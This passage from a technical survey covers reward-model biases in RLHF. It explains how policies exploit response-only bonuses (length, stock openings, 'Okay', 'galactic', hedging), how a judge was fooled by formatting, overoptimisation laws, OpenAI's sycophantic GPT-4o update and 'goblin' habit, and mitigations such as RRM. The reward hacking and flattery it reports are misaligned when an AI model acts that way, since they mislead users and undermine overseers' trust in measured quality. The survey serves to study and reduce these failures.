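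Some reversals are not clearly mistakes. A person might reasonably trust a response less after reading a warning about it. An endorsement deserves no credit, because any response could include one, but the experiment always added both a warning and an endorsement. Some paraphrases also changed the tone. One turned a measured reply to someone who drinks to relax into a breezy one that began with "Wow", which a rater might well like less.

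### Openings and prefixes

There is less evidence about stock openings. The experiment with the added phrase "Sure, here is the response:" showed that a reward model can learn to favour a stock opening, but it did not show how common such preferences are in models trained on unaltered data.

*UNMASK* found related cues in the labels of RewardBench 2. Didactic openings helped predict the chosen response in the maths part, as did Markdown headers in the factual accuracy part. In the safety part, apologetic refusals were an extremely strong cue, with an odds ratio of 161. These results describe the benchmark, not any reward model, but a model that favoured such openings would score higher than it deserved.

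*Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) measured how short prefixes that identify a demographic group change a reward model's preferences. It found racial and gender bias in models trained on a variety of open datasets. The bias appeared with every architecture tested, which suggests that the models learned it from the data.

### Praise and agreement

Sycophancy covers both praise and agreement. Praise such as "What an insightful question" is a response-only feature, because a reader can recognise it without seeing the question. Agreement usually depends on the prompt as well. For example, the sentence "Modern art takes less skill than classical painting" agrees with a user who has called modern art lazy but contradicts one who has defended it.

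Bharadwaj and colleagues tested flattery and agreement together. They used prompts that expressed opinions, and rewrote each response to validate the user's view and mirror the user's language. Raters preferred the more agreeable version about half the time, and the reward models slightly less often. The three language models used as judges preferred it in about 75% to 85% of pairs. We can't tell from these figures whether the judges were responding to the flattering tone or to the agreement.

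Fein and colleagues isolated the effect of agreement with the user by changing only the prompt. They selected questions where a reward model scored the correct answer highest, then added a suggested answer to the user's message. The last row of the table shows the calculated result for a model that ignores the prompt.

| Reward model | Agrees with a wrong suggestion | Agrees with a correct suggestion |
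|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Allen AI's Llama-3.1-8B reward model | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| DeBERTa-based model | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| A model that ignores the prompt | 0% | 100% |

A model that ignored the prompt would get a perfect result, because it ranked the correct answer first before the user made a suggestion, and a suggestion in the prompt couldn't change that ranking. Favouring agreement is therefore a fault in how the reward model uses the prompt, which is the c(x, y) part of the reward. Making a reward model more sensitive to the prompt won't necessarily reduce this kind of sycophancy and could make it worse.

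Some of the errors in the table have a cause other than deference to the user. The DeBERTa model accepted correct suggestions slightly less often than wrong ones, so it wasn't deferring. Any suggestion seems to have disrupted its ranking. Allen AI's model accepted nearly every correct suggestion and more than half of the wrong ones, which looks much more like deference.

### Testing whether a preference is an error

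*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh et al., 2025) divides the attributes of a response into causal ones, such as factual accuracy and relevance, which determine its quality for the given query, and spurious ones, such as length and formatting, which don't. But the right length depends on the prompt, so it makes more sense to judge a reward model's preference for a feature separately for each prompt.

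One test is to see whether the preference persists when the prompt calls for the opposite. Take a long and a short response with the same correct content. Let g₁ be the reward gap in favour of the long one when the user asks for a full explanation, and g₂ the gap when the user asks for one sentence. With two equally weighted prompts, the prompt-free gap is

d = (g₁ + g₂)/2,

and the effect of the request is

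s = (g₁ − g₂)/2.

The reward model chooses correctly under both prompts only if s is larger than the absolute value of d. The invented cases below show three possible outcomes.

| g₁ | g₂ | d | s | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −3 | 1 | 4 | Correct under both prompts |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 2 | The request has an effect, but the bonus for length outweighs it |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | The request has no effect |

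The second and third reward models both score the wrong response higher for the user who wanted one sentence. Reducing the second model's length bonus or making its score depend more on the request would fix its error, but the third model hasn't learned to use the request at all.

The same test works for other features. A list is wrong when the prompt asks for flowing prose, and jargon is wrong when it asks for an explanation for a child. *RM-Bench* tests refusals this way. A refusal is the right response to a question about making a bomb but the wrong one to a question about killing an enemy in a video game, so a reward model that always favoured apologetic refusals would fail on the second. *RMGAP* tests style, but its responses can differ in several aspects of style at once, so we can't tell from its results which feature caused an error.

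Most users don't say how long an answer should be, and a reward model could score explicit requests correctly but still misjudge responses when the user hasn't specified such things. In those cases, the best available standard is which of the same two responses people prefer. By this standard, the reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested were wrong about length and jargon but roughly right about lists. They might still favour a list when a user has asked for prose.

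Treating every preference for length as an error causes new mistakes. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Bu and colleagues in which two methods of reducing length bias more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators preferred the longer response.

Changing the request is the wrong test for features such as correct spelling, which nearly every prompt calls for, and for confidence, which should depend mainly on whether the answer is correct. Fein and colleagues therefore propose that, on questions the reward model is able to judge, a direct correct answer should score highest, followed by a hedged correct answer, a hedged wrong answer and a direct wrong answer. All five of their reward models violated this order by preferring direct wrong answers to hedged wrong ones.

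## How does a model trained on such a reward exploit it?

A reward model's preference for jargon or a confident tone does little harm until developers use its scores to select responses or train a policy. Selection and training both amplify small preferences that hold across many prompts, so a feature that adds slightly to the score can spread from a few of a policy's responses to most of them.

### From a small bonus to a habit

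Under the KL-penalised objective, the best policy is proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ). Dividing the probability of one response by that of another cancels Z(x) and leaves the odds between them:

π(y₁ | x) / π(y₂ | x) = [ π_ref(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x) ] · exp( [ r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ] / β ).

The reward gap is the sum of a prompt-free part, Δb, and a prompt-related part, Δc, so the last factor equals exp(Δb/β) · exp(Δc/β). Because exp(Δb/β) does not depend on the prompt, a prompt-free advantage multiplies the odds by the same factor under every prompt.

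Suppose a stock opening adds 0.5 to the score and β is 0.1. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 0.5 means labellers would prefer the response with the opening only 62% of the time. But training multiplies the policy's odds of using the opening by e⁵, or about 148. If 1% of responses had the opening before training and were otherwise as good as the rest, 60% have it afterwards. The table repeats the calculation for other values.

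| Share of responses before training | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 13% | 96% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 60% | 99.6% |
| 10% | 23% | 94% | over 99.9% |

The KL penalty doesn't prevent this because it is smaller than the gain in reward. At β = 0.1, going from 1% to 60% raises the average score by 0.30, while the KL divergence of 2.1 subtracts only 0.21.

A prompt can still override the bonus. If the user asks for an answer without any introduction and the reward model deducts 2 points for the opening, the net gap is −1.5 and the opening almost disappears. If the reward model deducts only 0.3, the odds of the opening still rise by a factor of 7. Usually, the prompt is irrelevant to the opening, and the bonus applies in full.

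When a response has several rewarded features, their bonuses add, so the factors by which they raise its odds multiply. At β = 0.1, three features worth 0.2 each raise the odds of a response that has all three by a factor of about 400. For a feature that varies by degree, such as length, training shifts the whole distribution. If a prompt's responses average 200 words with a standard deviation of 50, and each extra word adds 0.002 to the score, the average rises to 250 words at the same β.

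The formula can also be solved for the reward, as in the derivation of DPO. *IR3* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses this to infer a reward from a policy's behaviour. The method trains a network to tell the policy's responses from those of the starting model, and the network's scores had a correlation of at least 0.89 with the reward used to train the policy.

### What best-of-n sampling selects

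If a reward model always scores responses with a certain feature above those without it, best-of-n sampling will select a response with that feature whenever at least one of the n samples has it. If each sample has the feature with probability p, this happens with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 5%, that probability is 34% at n = 8 and 96% at n = 64.

Liu and colleagues' experiment with the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" can be compared with this ceiling. For each test prompt, they sampled 8 or 64 responses from the language model Gemma-2-9b-it, added the phrase to the start of a random share of them, and recorded how often the highest-scoring response had it. The table gives the calculated ceiling for each share they used. If the phrase had no effect on the reward model's scores, the percentage of winners with the phrase would match the share in the first column.

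| Share of samples with the phrase | Ceiling at n = 8 | Ceiling at n = 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 34% | 96% |
| 10% | 57% | 99.9% |
| 20% | 83% | nearly 100% |
| 50% | 99.6% | nearly 100% |

Liu and colleagues plot the measured shares but don't list the values. Because they assigned the phrase at random, it couldn't have indicated a better response, so any excess over the first column is due to the phrase itself.

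A real preference will usually fall short of the ceiling. If scores have a standard deviation of 1, a phrase that appears in 5% of samples and adds 1 point will appear in about 14% of winners at n = 8 and 29% at n = 64. Drawing more samples increases the phrase's share of winners even when the bonus is moderate.

Selecting responses by reward can also favor long ones. The responses that Liu and colleagues' ordinary reward model, trained without the planted phrase, scored highest out of eight averaged 3,072 characters, compared with 1,770 for the model trained on rebalanced data. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), a study of best-of-n sampling, describes a long mathematics response with many reasoning steps that had the wrong answer and the wrong format, but that the reward model scored at the 99.8th percentile. According to the study, this is a particular risk when n is large, because more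 elaborate responses become available.

### Why no intent is needed

None of this requires the policy to represent what the reward model scores highly. Best-of-n sampling doesn't change the language model at all. In the added-phrase experiment, the researchers inserted the phrase after the model had finished writing, so the model could not have been trying to exploit anything.

Reinforcement learning can teach a policy to exploit a flaw in its reward without the policy being aware of the flaw. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several responses to the same prompt and subtracts their average reward from each one's reward. It then makes responses with a positive result more likely and the others less likely. Suppose two of 16 equally good responses get a bonus of 0.5 for beginning with "Okay". After the subtraction, those two have +0.44 and the other 14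 have −0.06. The update makes the two responses more likely, including the word "Okay", whatever the reason for the bonus.

The policy uses the same parameters for all prompts, so an update that makes "Okay" more likely after one prompt tends to do so after others. A bonus that doesn't depend on the prompt reinforces the same behavior on every prompt, while the content that earns prompt-related reward varies by prompt. We therefore expect a policy to learn a rewarded opening before it learns to give better answers.

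Training can only reinforce responses that the policy produces. If a rewarded style occurs in one response out of 10,000 and each training step samples 512 responses, the style will appear about once every 20 steps. This may be why exploitation can start suddenly, and in only some runs.

*When the Judge Gets Played* (2026) describes a run in which Qwen3-4B, a small language model, was trained to answer questions, with GPT-4o judging whether its answers were correct. After about 400 steps, its judged accuracy on a separate set of factual questions jumped from about 5% to about 95%, but only 6.7% of the answers judged correct contained the reference answer. Qwen3-4B had begun to use headers, bullets and bold type, and GPT-4o accepted answers in this style as correct. Runs with other models and other combinations of rewards showed nothing unusual. GPT-4o was a prompted judge rather than a reward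 model trained on preference pairs, but its verdicts served as the reward in the same way.

### Length as the main source of reward

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the gain from RLHF came from length, a feature of the response alone. They trained policies with 7 billion parameters on three preference datasets. WebGPT contains long answers to general questions, Stack contains technical answers ranked by upvotes, and RLCD contains conversations with automatically generated preferences. They grouped responses into bands of 20 tokens and compared scores before and after training within each band. Length can't explain improvements within a band, apart from the effect of small length differences inside it.

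| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before training (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after training (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

On WebGPT, nearly all of the gain in reward came from longer responses. This estimate is uncertain because few responses from before and after training were close enough in length to compare. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with a KL penalty three times as large, which kept the two sets of responses closer in length. The share of the gain not due to length was still only 15%. The higher share on Stack may be partly due to a length limit, since responses there were already close to it before training.

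They then replaced the reward model with a formula that only counts tokens:

1 − | length / L − 1 |,

where L is a target length for the dataset. This reward never uses the prompt, so in terms of the decomposition it consists entirely of b(y). A panel of simulated annotators, built from OpenAI models, compared the resulting policies with the model before training. In the table, 50% means no improvement.

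| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Length formula | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Longest of eight samples, no training | 48% | 57% | 52% |

A reward that ignored the prompt thus reproduced almost all of the measured benefit. The simulated annotators' own preference for length may explain part of this, but not all of it, because on WebGPT the policy trained with the formula averaged 118 tokens and did better than the longest of eight samples, which averaged 141. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discourages repetitive padding, so the policy has to reach the target length with more descriptive text. Without the penalty, the formula's win rate on RLCD fell from 64% to 51%.

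The experiment shows that the learned reward models added little beyond a preference for length, but it doesn't show that longer responses were worse. It also used small models and early reward models. Fein and colleagues found that some newer reward models penalise length, so the 2023 percentages should not be applied to current systems. What a policy exploits depends on the reward model, and recent policies have developed other habits.

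### When a higher score means a worse response

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how the true reward changes as optimisation continues. Human judgements of every intermediate policy would have been too expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" standard. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller proxy reward models on most of these labels, then optimised against the proxies with best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning.

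The proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold score followed

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n,

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

Here α and β are fitted constants, and β is not the weight of the KL penalty. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence at the peak. For reinforcement learning, it returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed its prediction up to n = 60,000.

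Larger proxy reward models and more preference data raised the gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did little better than chance. Larger policies gained less from optimisation than smaller ones but did not over-optimise more, and their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Independent, normally distributed noise in the proxy can't explain the fall in true reward. If the proxy equals the true reward plus such noise, and the two have the same variance, then on average half of any rise in the proxy is a rise in the true reward. The true reward grows more slowly than the score, but it never drops. Gao and colleagues conclude that either the noise has a different distribution or another kind of error is at work. If a few responses have extremely large random errors, for example, selecting for ever higher scores eventually selects for error instead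 of quality. A systematic error such as a length bonus could also cause a fall. If longer answers are better up to 300 words and worse beyond that, but the score keeps rising with every word, the policy will first improve its answers and then pad them.

Gao and colleagues did not measure which features the policies exploited, so their curves do not show that prompt-free reward caused the fall. The gold standard was itself a reward model, so if it favoured length, it could have scored padding that people would dislike as an improvement.

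*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same pattern in DPO and related methods. It fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to them, using GPT-4's judgements to measure quality. These policies also got worse after a point, even though they had no separate reward model to exploit. Smaller policies, and those with a smaller KL budget, relied more on simple features such as length. The effect of dataset size is less settled. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the number of preference pairs without finding an explicit law for it.

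The effect of the KL penalty seems to depend on the set-up. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it only made the gold score level off earlier, and policies at the same KL divergence had the same gold score with or without it. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma2-2B for two epochs, and its proxy reward rose while its win rate fell. Raising the penalty's weight from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the proxy reward and improved the win rate. These findings are compatible if a larger penalty mainly stops the policy from moving as far in the same number of steps. Fu and colleagues consider reward hacking unavoidable if training goes on long enough.

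### Habits of recent policies

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, observed the same divergence in Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a model with 35 billion parameters. They trained it on two tasks, writing a counsellor's next reply to a patient and writing short stories. The counselling reward model had learned from clinical psychologists' preferences, and the story reward model from readers' preferences. In both tasks, the reward kept rising over 200 training steps while scores on an outside benchmark rose and then fell.

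| Task and benchmark | Best checkpoint | After 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Counselling, MindEval | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Stories, EQ-Bench Creative Writing | 58.9 | 54.8 |

Language models score the responses in MindEval. Two other judge models also gave lower scores late in training than at the peak, which makes it less likely that a quirk of one judge caused the decline.

The outputs became very uniform. The share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. By the end of training, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt asked for. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, calls this type of failure reward-form hacking, in which a policy converges on high-scoring templates regardless of the input.

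Opening a reply with "Okay" is a fault only when the model does it repeatedly, and a reward model that scores each response by itself can't penalise repetition across replies. Accordingly, the MindEval score that fell most was the one for whether replies are natural and free of formulaic structure, from 3.29 at the best checkpoint to 2.52 near the end of training.

Giving the reward model more context did not prevent this. Baldo and colleagues also trained a policy on conversations with up to four of its own replies, so that the reward model could see earlier replies when it scored later ones. The benchmark score again fell as the reward rose, and the policy exploited some of the same patterns.

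Correcting the reward model's known faults did not stop policies from exploiting it either. Baldo and colleagues added about 15,000 pairs to the model's original 30,000. Each new pair contrasted a high-scoring reply without the unwanted patterns against a reply that had them. The retrained model's accuracy on test pairs was 78.6%, compared with 78.5% before. A policy trained on it still got worse on MindEval as its reward rose, and most of the patterns it exploited were new.

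"Okay" and "galactic" are response-only features, and they spread across prompts as the formula for a prompt-free bonus predicts, but this doesn't prove that the reward model gave those exact words a bonus. It may have favored stories set in space, which tend to use "galactic", or training may have amplified an early accident. Scoring the same stories with the word replaced would help separate these explanations. The policy's private reasoning gives some reason for caution, because the share of reasoning traces that named the online forum behind the story prompts rose from 1% to 59% even though the reward model did not score the reasoning.

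Rewards based on written criteria can fail in a similar way. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a Scale AI study, policies improved mainly on criteria that check whether the response contains something, while their responses became less factually correct, concise and relevant.

### Different scores for equally good responses

A policy can learn bad behavior from a reward model even if that model ranks every good response above every bad one. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the request "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019", which has several correct answers. One Skywork reward model scored Novak Djokovic −1.3 and Robert Farah −19.3, though both won titles that year. Jack Sock, who did not win, scored −18.8.

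Ordinary accuracy tests combine two abilities of a reward model. Discriminative ability is the probability that a better response scores higher than a worse one. Specificity is the probability that two equally good responses get the same score, within a tolerance. The table gives both for questions with several correct answers, with a tolerance of 10% of each prompt's score range.

| Reward model | Discriminative ability | Specificity |
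|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2% | 42.4% |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1% | 45.2% |
| GRM | 97.0% | 41.4% |
| ArmoRM | 93.3% | 35.4% |

The low specificity matters because reinforcement learning uses every difference in score. When all the responses in a group are equally good, the differences in their scores carry no information about quality, but GRPO still makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Random differences would cancel out over many prompts, but the policy can learn a consistent pattern, such as a bonus for a certain tone.

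This may also help explain why policies improve before they get worse. Suppose quality differences at first contribute a variance of 1 to the scores within a group, and style differences contribute 0.25, or 20% of the total. Once the policy answers nearly every prompt well, the variance from quality might drop to 0.1, and style would then account for 71%.

Viswanathan and colleagues tested the effect by planting a preference for hedging words, such as "possibly" and "maybe", in their preference data. Most of the pairs contrasted a response that followed precise instructions with one that did not. In the remaining 10% or 20%, both responses were equally correct or equally wrong, and the chosen one used hedging words, so these pairs rewarded a feature of the response alone.

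Policies trained on the resulting reward models first got better at following instructions and then got worse, and the decline was clear when 20% of the pairs rewarded hedging. One policy answered a riddle with "I am a casino possibly a nightclub but likely a casino", and hedged even more after further training. When the researchers grouped similar scores and gave each group a single value, the policies hedged less and kept more of their accuracy. This is stronger causal evidence than the habits of "Okay" and "galactic", because the researchers had put a known preference into the data, but it does not show how large such preferences are in ordinary datasets.

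### Rare extreme scores

In the examples so far, the policy exploits small bonuses that many responses can earn. A reward model can also err by giving enormous scores to a few strange responses. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the error. They find that whether a KL penalty can keep optimisation safe depends on how quickly errors become rarer as their size increases.

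A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. If the reward error is heavy-tailed under π_ref, a policy can gain a great deal of proxy reward by producing extreme responses slightly more often, while hardly moving away from π_ref. For example, suppose the policy gives a response with an error above 1,000,000 once in 100,000 cases. This adds at least 10 to the average proxy reward. If the probability of an error above t under π_ref is 1/t², the change produces a KL divergence of about 0.00015. If the probability is e^(−t), the KL divergence is about 10.

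With heavy-tailed errors, the average proxy reward can grow without limit while the true reward stays at its original level. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They also prove that the best policy's true reward grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens if the error and the true reward are independent and both light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit.

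Their tests suggest that the reward models available at the time were light-tailed. The scores that Starling 7B-alpha gave to 16,000 responses from a Llama model were roughly normally distributed. A search for token sequences with extreme scores found only modest rewards, for sequences that the Llama model would almost never produce. Using the best of them in 1% of responses would raise the average reward by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of about 13. These tests covered only two small reward models, and they measured the tail of the score, which is only indirect evidence about the tail of the error.

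Light-tailed error doesn't rule out harm from a response-only bonus, because the result that light tails are safe also requires the error to be independent of quality. Suppose a feature makes a response worse by 1 point but adds 1.5 points of error, so the score rises by 0.5. The error is small and bounded, but it always comes with lower quality. At β = 0.1, a policy that used the feature in 1% of responses before training will use it in 60% afterward, and its average true reward will drop by 0.59. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that the errors of real reward models are probably not independent of quality.

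### Cases in released models

Two cases at OpenAI show that these problems can reach users, though the evidence that the cause was a reward based only on the response is much stronger in the second. In April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, then used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later because it was too sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

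The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. User feedback sometimes favours agreeable responses, so it had probably amplified the shift. The company called this an early assessment and published no experiment isolating any of the changes. Before the release, its standard evaluations had looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the model.

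The account supports the view that optimising a flawed proxy made the model worse, but it does not show that the reward ignored the prompt. A reward for agreeing with the user could have caused the same behaviour, and such a reward depends on the prompt.

The other case concerns a much narrower habit. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. Under the formula for the best policy, a reward advantage of only about β, or 0.1 in the earlier example, would raise the use of a rare word by 175%. OpenAI has not published the settings it used, so this calculation only illustrates how small a preference could be enough.

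ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins was concentrated in its optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. That is about 78 times as many mentions per response as elsewhere. OpenAI then compared training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same problem that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the outputs with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets it checked.

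This is good evidence that the reward favoured a response-only feature, because the comparison held the problem constant and covered many datasets. But it doesn't prove that the creature words themselves raised the scores, since outputs that mention goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, and the reward was supposed to favour playfulness. A stricter test would have been to edit only the creature words and score the outputs again.

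The habit of mentioning goblins also spread to responses without the Nerdy instructions, where mentions rose by nearly the same proportion during training. The reward can't have caused this directly, since OpenAI applied it only under the Nerdy personality. Instead, the policy carried the habit over to prompts where it had never been rewarded.

Reusing the model's outputs probably reinforced the habit. Responses with creature words ended up in the examples OpenAI used to fine-tune later models. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many of these responses, along with mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, so the company added an instruction to suppress creature words in Codex, its coding tool.

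## Can a reward model be trained to take the prompt into account?

OpenAI removed the reward that favoured goblins after its policies had picked up the habit. Other researchers try to prevent such habits by training reward models to rely less on the response alone. Most of their methods raise benchmark accuracy by a few points, and some make the selected responses much shorter. It is harder to show that the resulting models choose correctly between two on-topic responses when the request changes. One method trains specifically for this and succeeds on about 62% of test pairs.

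### Responses borrowed from other prompts

In ordinary preference data, both responses answer the prompt, so a reward model seldom has to check whether they do. Liu and colleagues change this with a method called RRM (robust reward model), which combines each prompt's two original responses with the responses to two other prompts, chosen at random. They keep the human label for the original pair, label an original response as better than any added one, and label two added responses as a tie.

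Suppose a prompt asks for the capital of Australia in one word, and a labeller preferred "Canberra" to a four-paragraph essay. The other two prompts asked for a pancake recipe and for tax advice. Some of the resulting pairs are:

| Response A | Response B | Label |
|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" | Essay on Canberra | A wins (human label) |
| "Canberra" | Pancake recipe | A wins |
| Essay on Canberra | Pancake recipe | A wins |
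| Pancake recipe | Tax advice | Tie |

The six responses form 15 pairs. One is the original, eight set an own response against a borrowed one, and six are ties.

The eight mixed pairs weaken every response-only shortcut at once, so researchers don't need to know which features are spurious. Across the dataset, each response wins as often under its own prompt as it loses under other prompts, so long responses and bold type are equally common among winners and losers. If the chosen response is longer in 60% of the original pairs, a rule that picks the longer response is right in 60% of those pairs but only 50% of the mixed pairs, or 51% overall.

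The ties directly penalise reward that doesn't depend on the prompt. Their loss is the average of the losses for the two opposite labels, so it rises from 0.69 when the two responses get equal rewards to 1.55 when the rewards differ by 3. This also penalises legitimate preferences, such as favouring a correctly spelled recipe over one full of mistakes.

Many of the 14 pairs added for each original pair are too easy to teach the model much. Liu and colleagues therefore ran an ordinary reward model on a random half of the added pairs and kept those where its predicted probability differed from the label by at least 0.2. This left about 1.7 million of 4.9 million pairs, which they added to the 700,000 originals. In the combined data, the winning responses were shorter on average than the losing ones. We would expect this, because the filter keeps pairs in which the ordinary model scored a long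 borrowed response too highly.

### Do off-topic responses teach fine distinctions?

Liu and colleagues trained Gemma-2-9b-it as a pairwise model, which reads two responses and predicts which is better. The added pairs raised its accuracy on RewardBench from 80.61% to 84.15%. Chat Hard improved from 51.54% to 65.57% and Safety from 78.54% to 83.90%, but Reasoning fell from 94.58% to 90.62%. Liu and colleagues suggest that artifacts matter less in maths and code, which would explain a small gain in Reasoning but not a loss.

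They also used both reward models to select responses and to label pairs for DPO. The table gives results on AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model compares each response with one from GPT-4. The length-controlled win rate estimates what the win rate would be if both responses were equally long.

| Method | Reward model's training data | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Average length (characters) |
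|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 64 | Ordinary | 57.6% | 40.5% | 2,992 |
| Best of 64 | With borrowed responses | 63.0% | 62.8% | 1,770 |
| DPO | Ordinary | 41.1% | 33.5% | 2,416 |
| DPO | With borrowed responses | 43.3% | 52.5% | 1,723 |
| DPO | With borrowed responses, no ties | 43.2% | 51.7% | 1,722 |

The raw win rate rose by only 5.4 points for best-of-64 and 2.2 for DPO, so the main effect was that much shorter responses won slightly more often. Leaving out the ties made little difference, presumably because the mixed pairs already balance the artifacts.

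Because all 64 candidates answer the same prompt, the drop in length shows that a correction learned from off-topic responses carries over to choices between on-topic ones. The added data doesn't guarantee this. Suppose a reward model gives every off-topic response 0, and every on-topic response 5 plus a bonus for length. It ranks every mixed pair correctly, with a loss of at most 0.007, and gives tied responses equal scores, but it still scores the longer of two on-topic responses higher. Liu and colleagues state as a proposition that training on the added pairs removes the causal link from artifacts to the label, but this model fits those pairs and retains the link. The network they trained seems to have learned such a conditional bonus only partly, if at all.

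A reward model can also stop relying on a wrong cue without learning a right one. Ordinary models do badly on Chat Hard, where the worse response in many pairs is a well-written answer to a similar but different instruction. Training on borrowed responses teaches a model to make a similar distinction, so the gain on Chat Hard is less informative about how well the model judges two responses that both answer the instruction.

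Other groups have trained RRM as a baseline. The table gives the change in RewardBench accuracy, in percentage points, compared with ordinary training.

| Who ran it | Reward model | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B, pairwise | +14.0 | +5.4 | −4.0 |
| Mao and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | +6 | +8 | +4 |
| Lu and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B | +4.6 | −8.8 | +8.5 |
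| Srivastava and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B, pairwise | +7.4 | −2.8 | +1.4 |
| Srivastava and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B, single scores | +10.3 | +3.8 | +3.2 |

Only the improvement on Chat Hard is consistent. The reruns used different data. Also, a model that scores one response at a time has no natural way to express a tie, so Lu and colleagues had to penalise the squared score difference.

RRM's labelling rules may explain some of the losses on Safety. Suppose the chosen response to a harmful request refuses and the rejected one complies. A refusal borrowed from another harmful request, such as "I can't help with that", would suit this prompt just as well as the original refusal. But RRM labels the harmful answer as better than the borrowed refusal, because the harmful answer was written for this prompt. How often this happens depends on the share of harmful requests in the data and on how generic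 the refusals are.

### Training on pairs that the shortcut gets wrong

Mao and colleagues avoid training on mismatched prompts and responses. They use the prompt-free gap d between the chosen and rejected response to decide which of the original pairs to train on:

1. Draw a pair from the dataset and compute d with the current reward model.
2. If d is below a threshold, which starts at 0, put the pair in the batch. Otherwise return it to the dataset for later, up to a limited number of times.
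3. When the batch is full, update the reward model with the usual Bradley–Terry loss.
4. Split all the values of d computed in this round into a low and a high cluster, and move the threshold a little towards the boundary between them.

Suppose the values in one round are −1.5, −0.5, 0.2, 3.1 and 3.9. The cluster means are −0.6 and 3.5, so the boundary is their midpoint, 1.45. If the old threshold was 0 and keeps a weight of 0.9, the new one is 0.145. The slow adjustment prevents a single unusual batch from changing the selection.

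Ordinary training already concentrates on pairs with a small total gap, so the two methods differ most when the prompt-free and prompt-related parts of the gap have opposite signs. Suppose two pairs each have a total gap of 0.5. In the first, the prompt-free gap is 3 and the prompt-related gap is −2.5. In the second, they are −1 and 1.5. The Bradley–Terry loss gives both pairs equal weight, though training on the first may only enlarge the bias toward the chosen response. Mao and colleagues postpone the first pair and train on the second, where even an increase in the prompt-free gap would reduce an existing bias against the chosen response.

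They compared this with ordinary training and RRM on 300,000 pairs from the dataset that Liu and colleagues used. The table shows average RewardBench accuracy over three runs, and results for the smaller SHP dataset.

| Base model and data | Ordinary | RRM | Prioritised pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, mixed dataset | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Mistral 7B, mixed dataset | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Llama 3 8B, SHP | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
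| Mistral 7B, SHP | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.64 |

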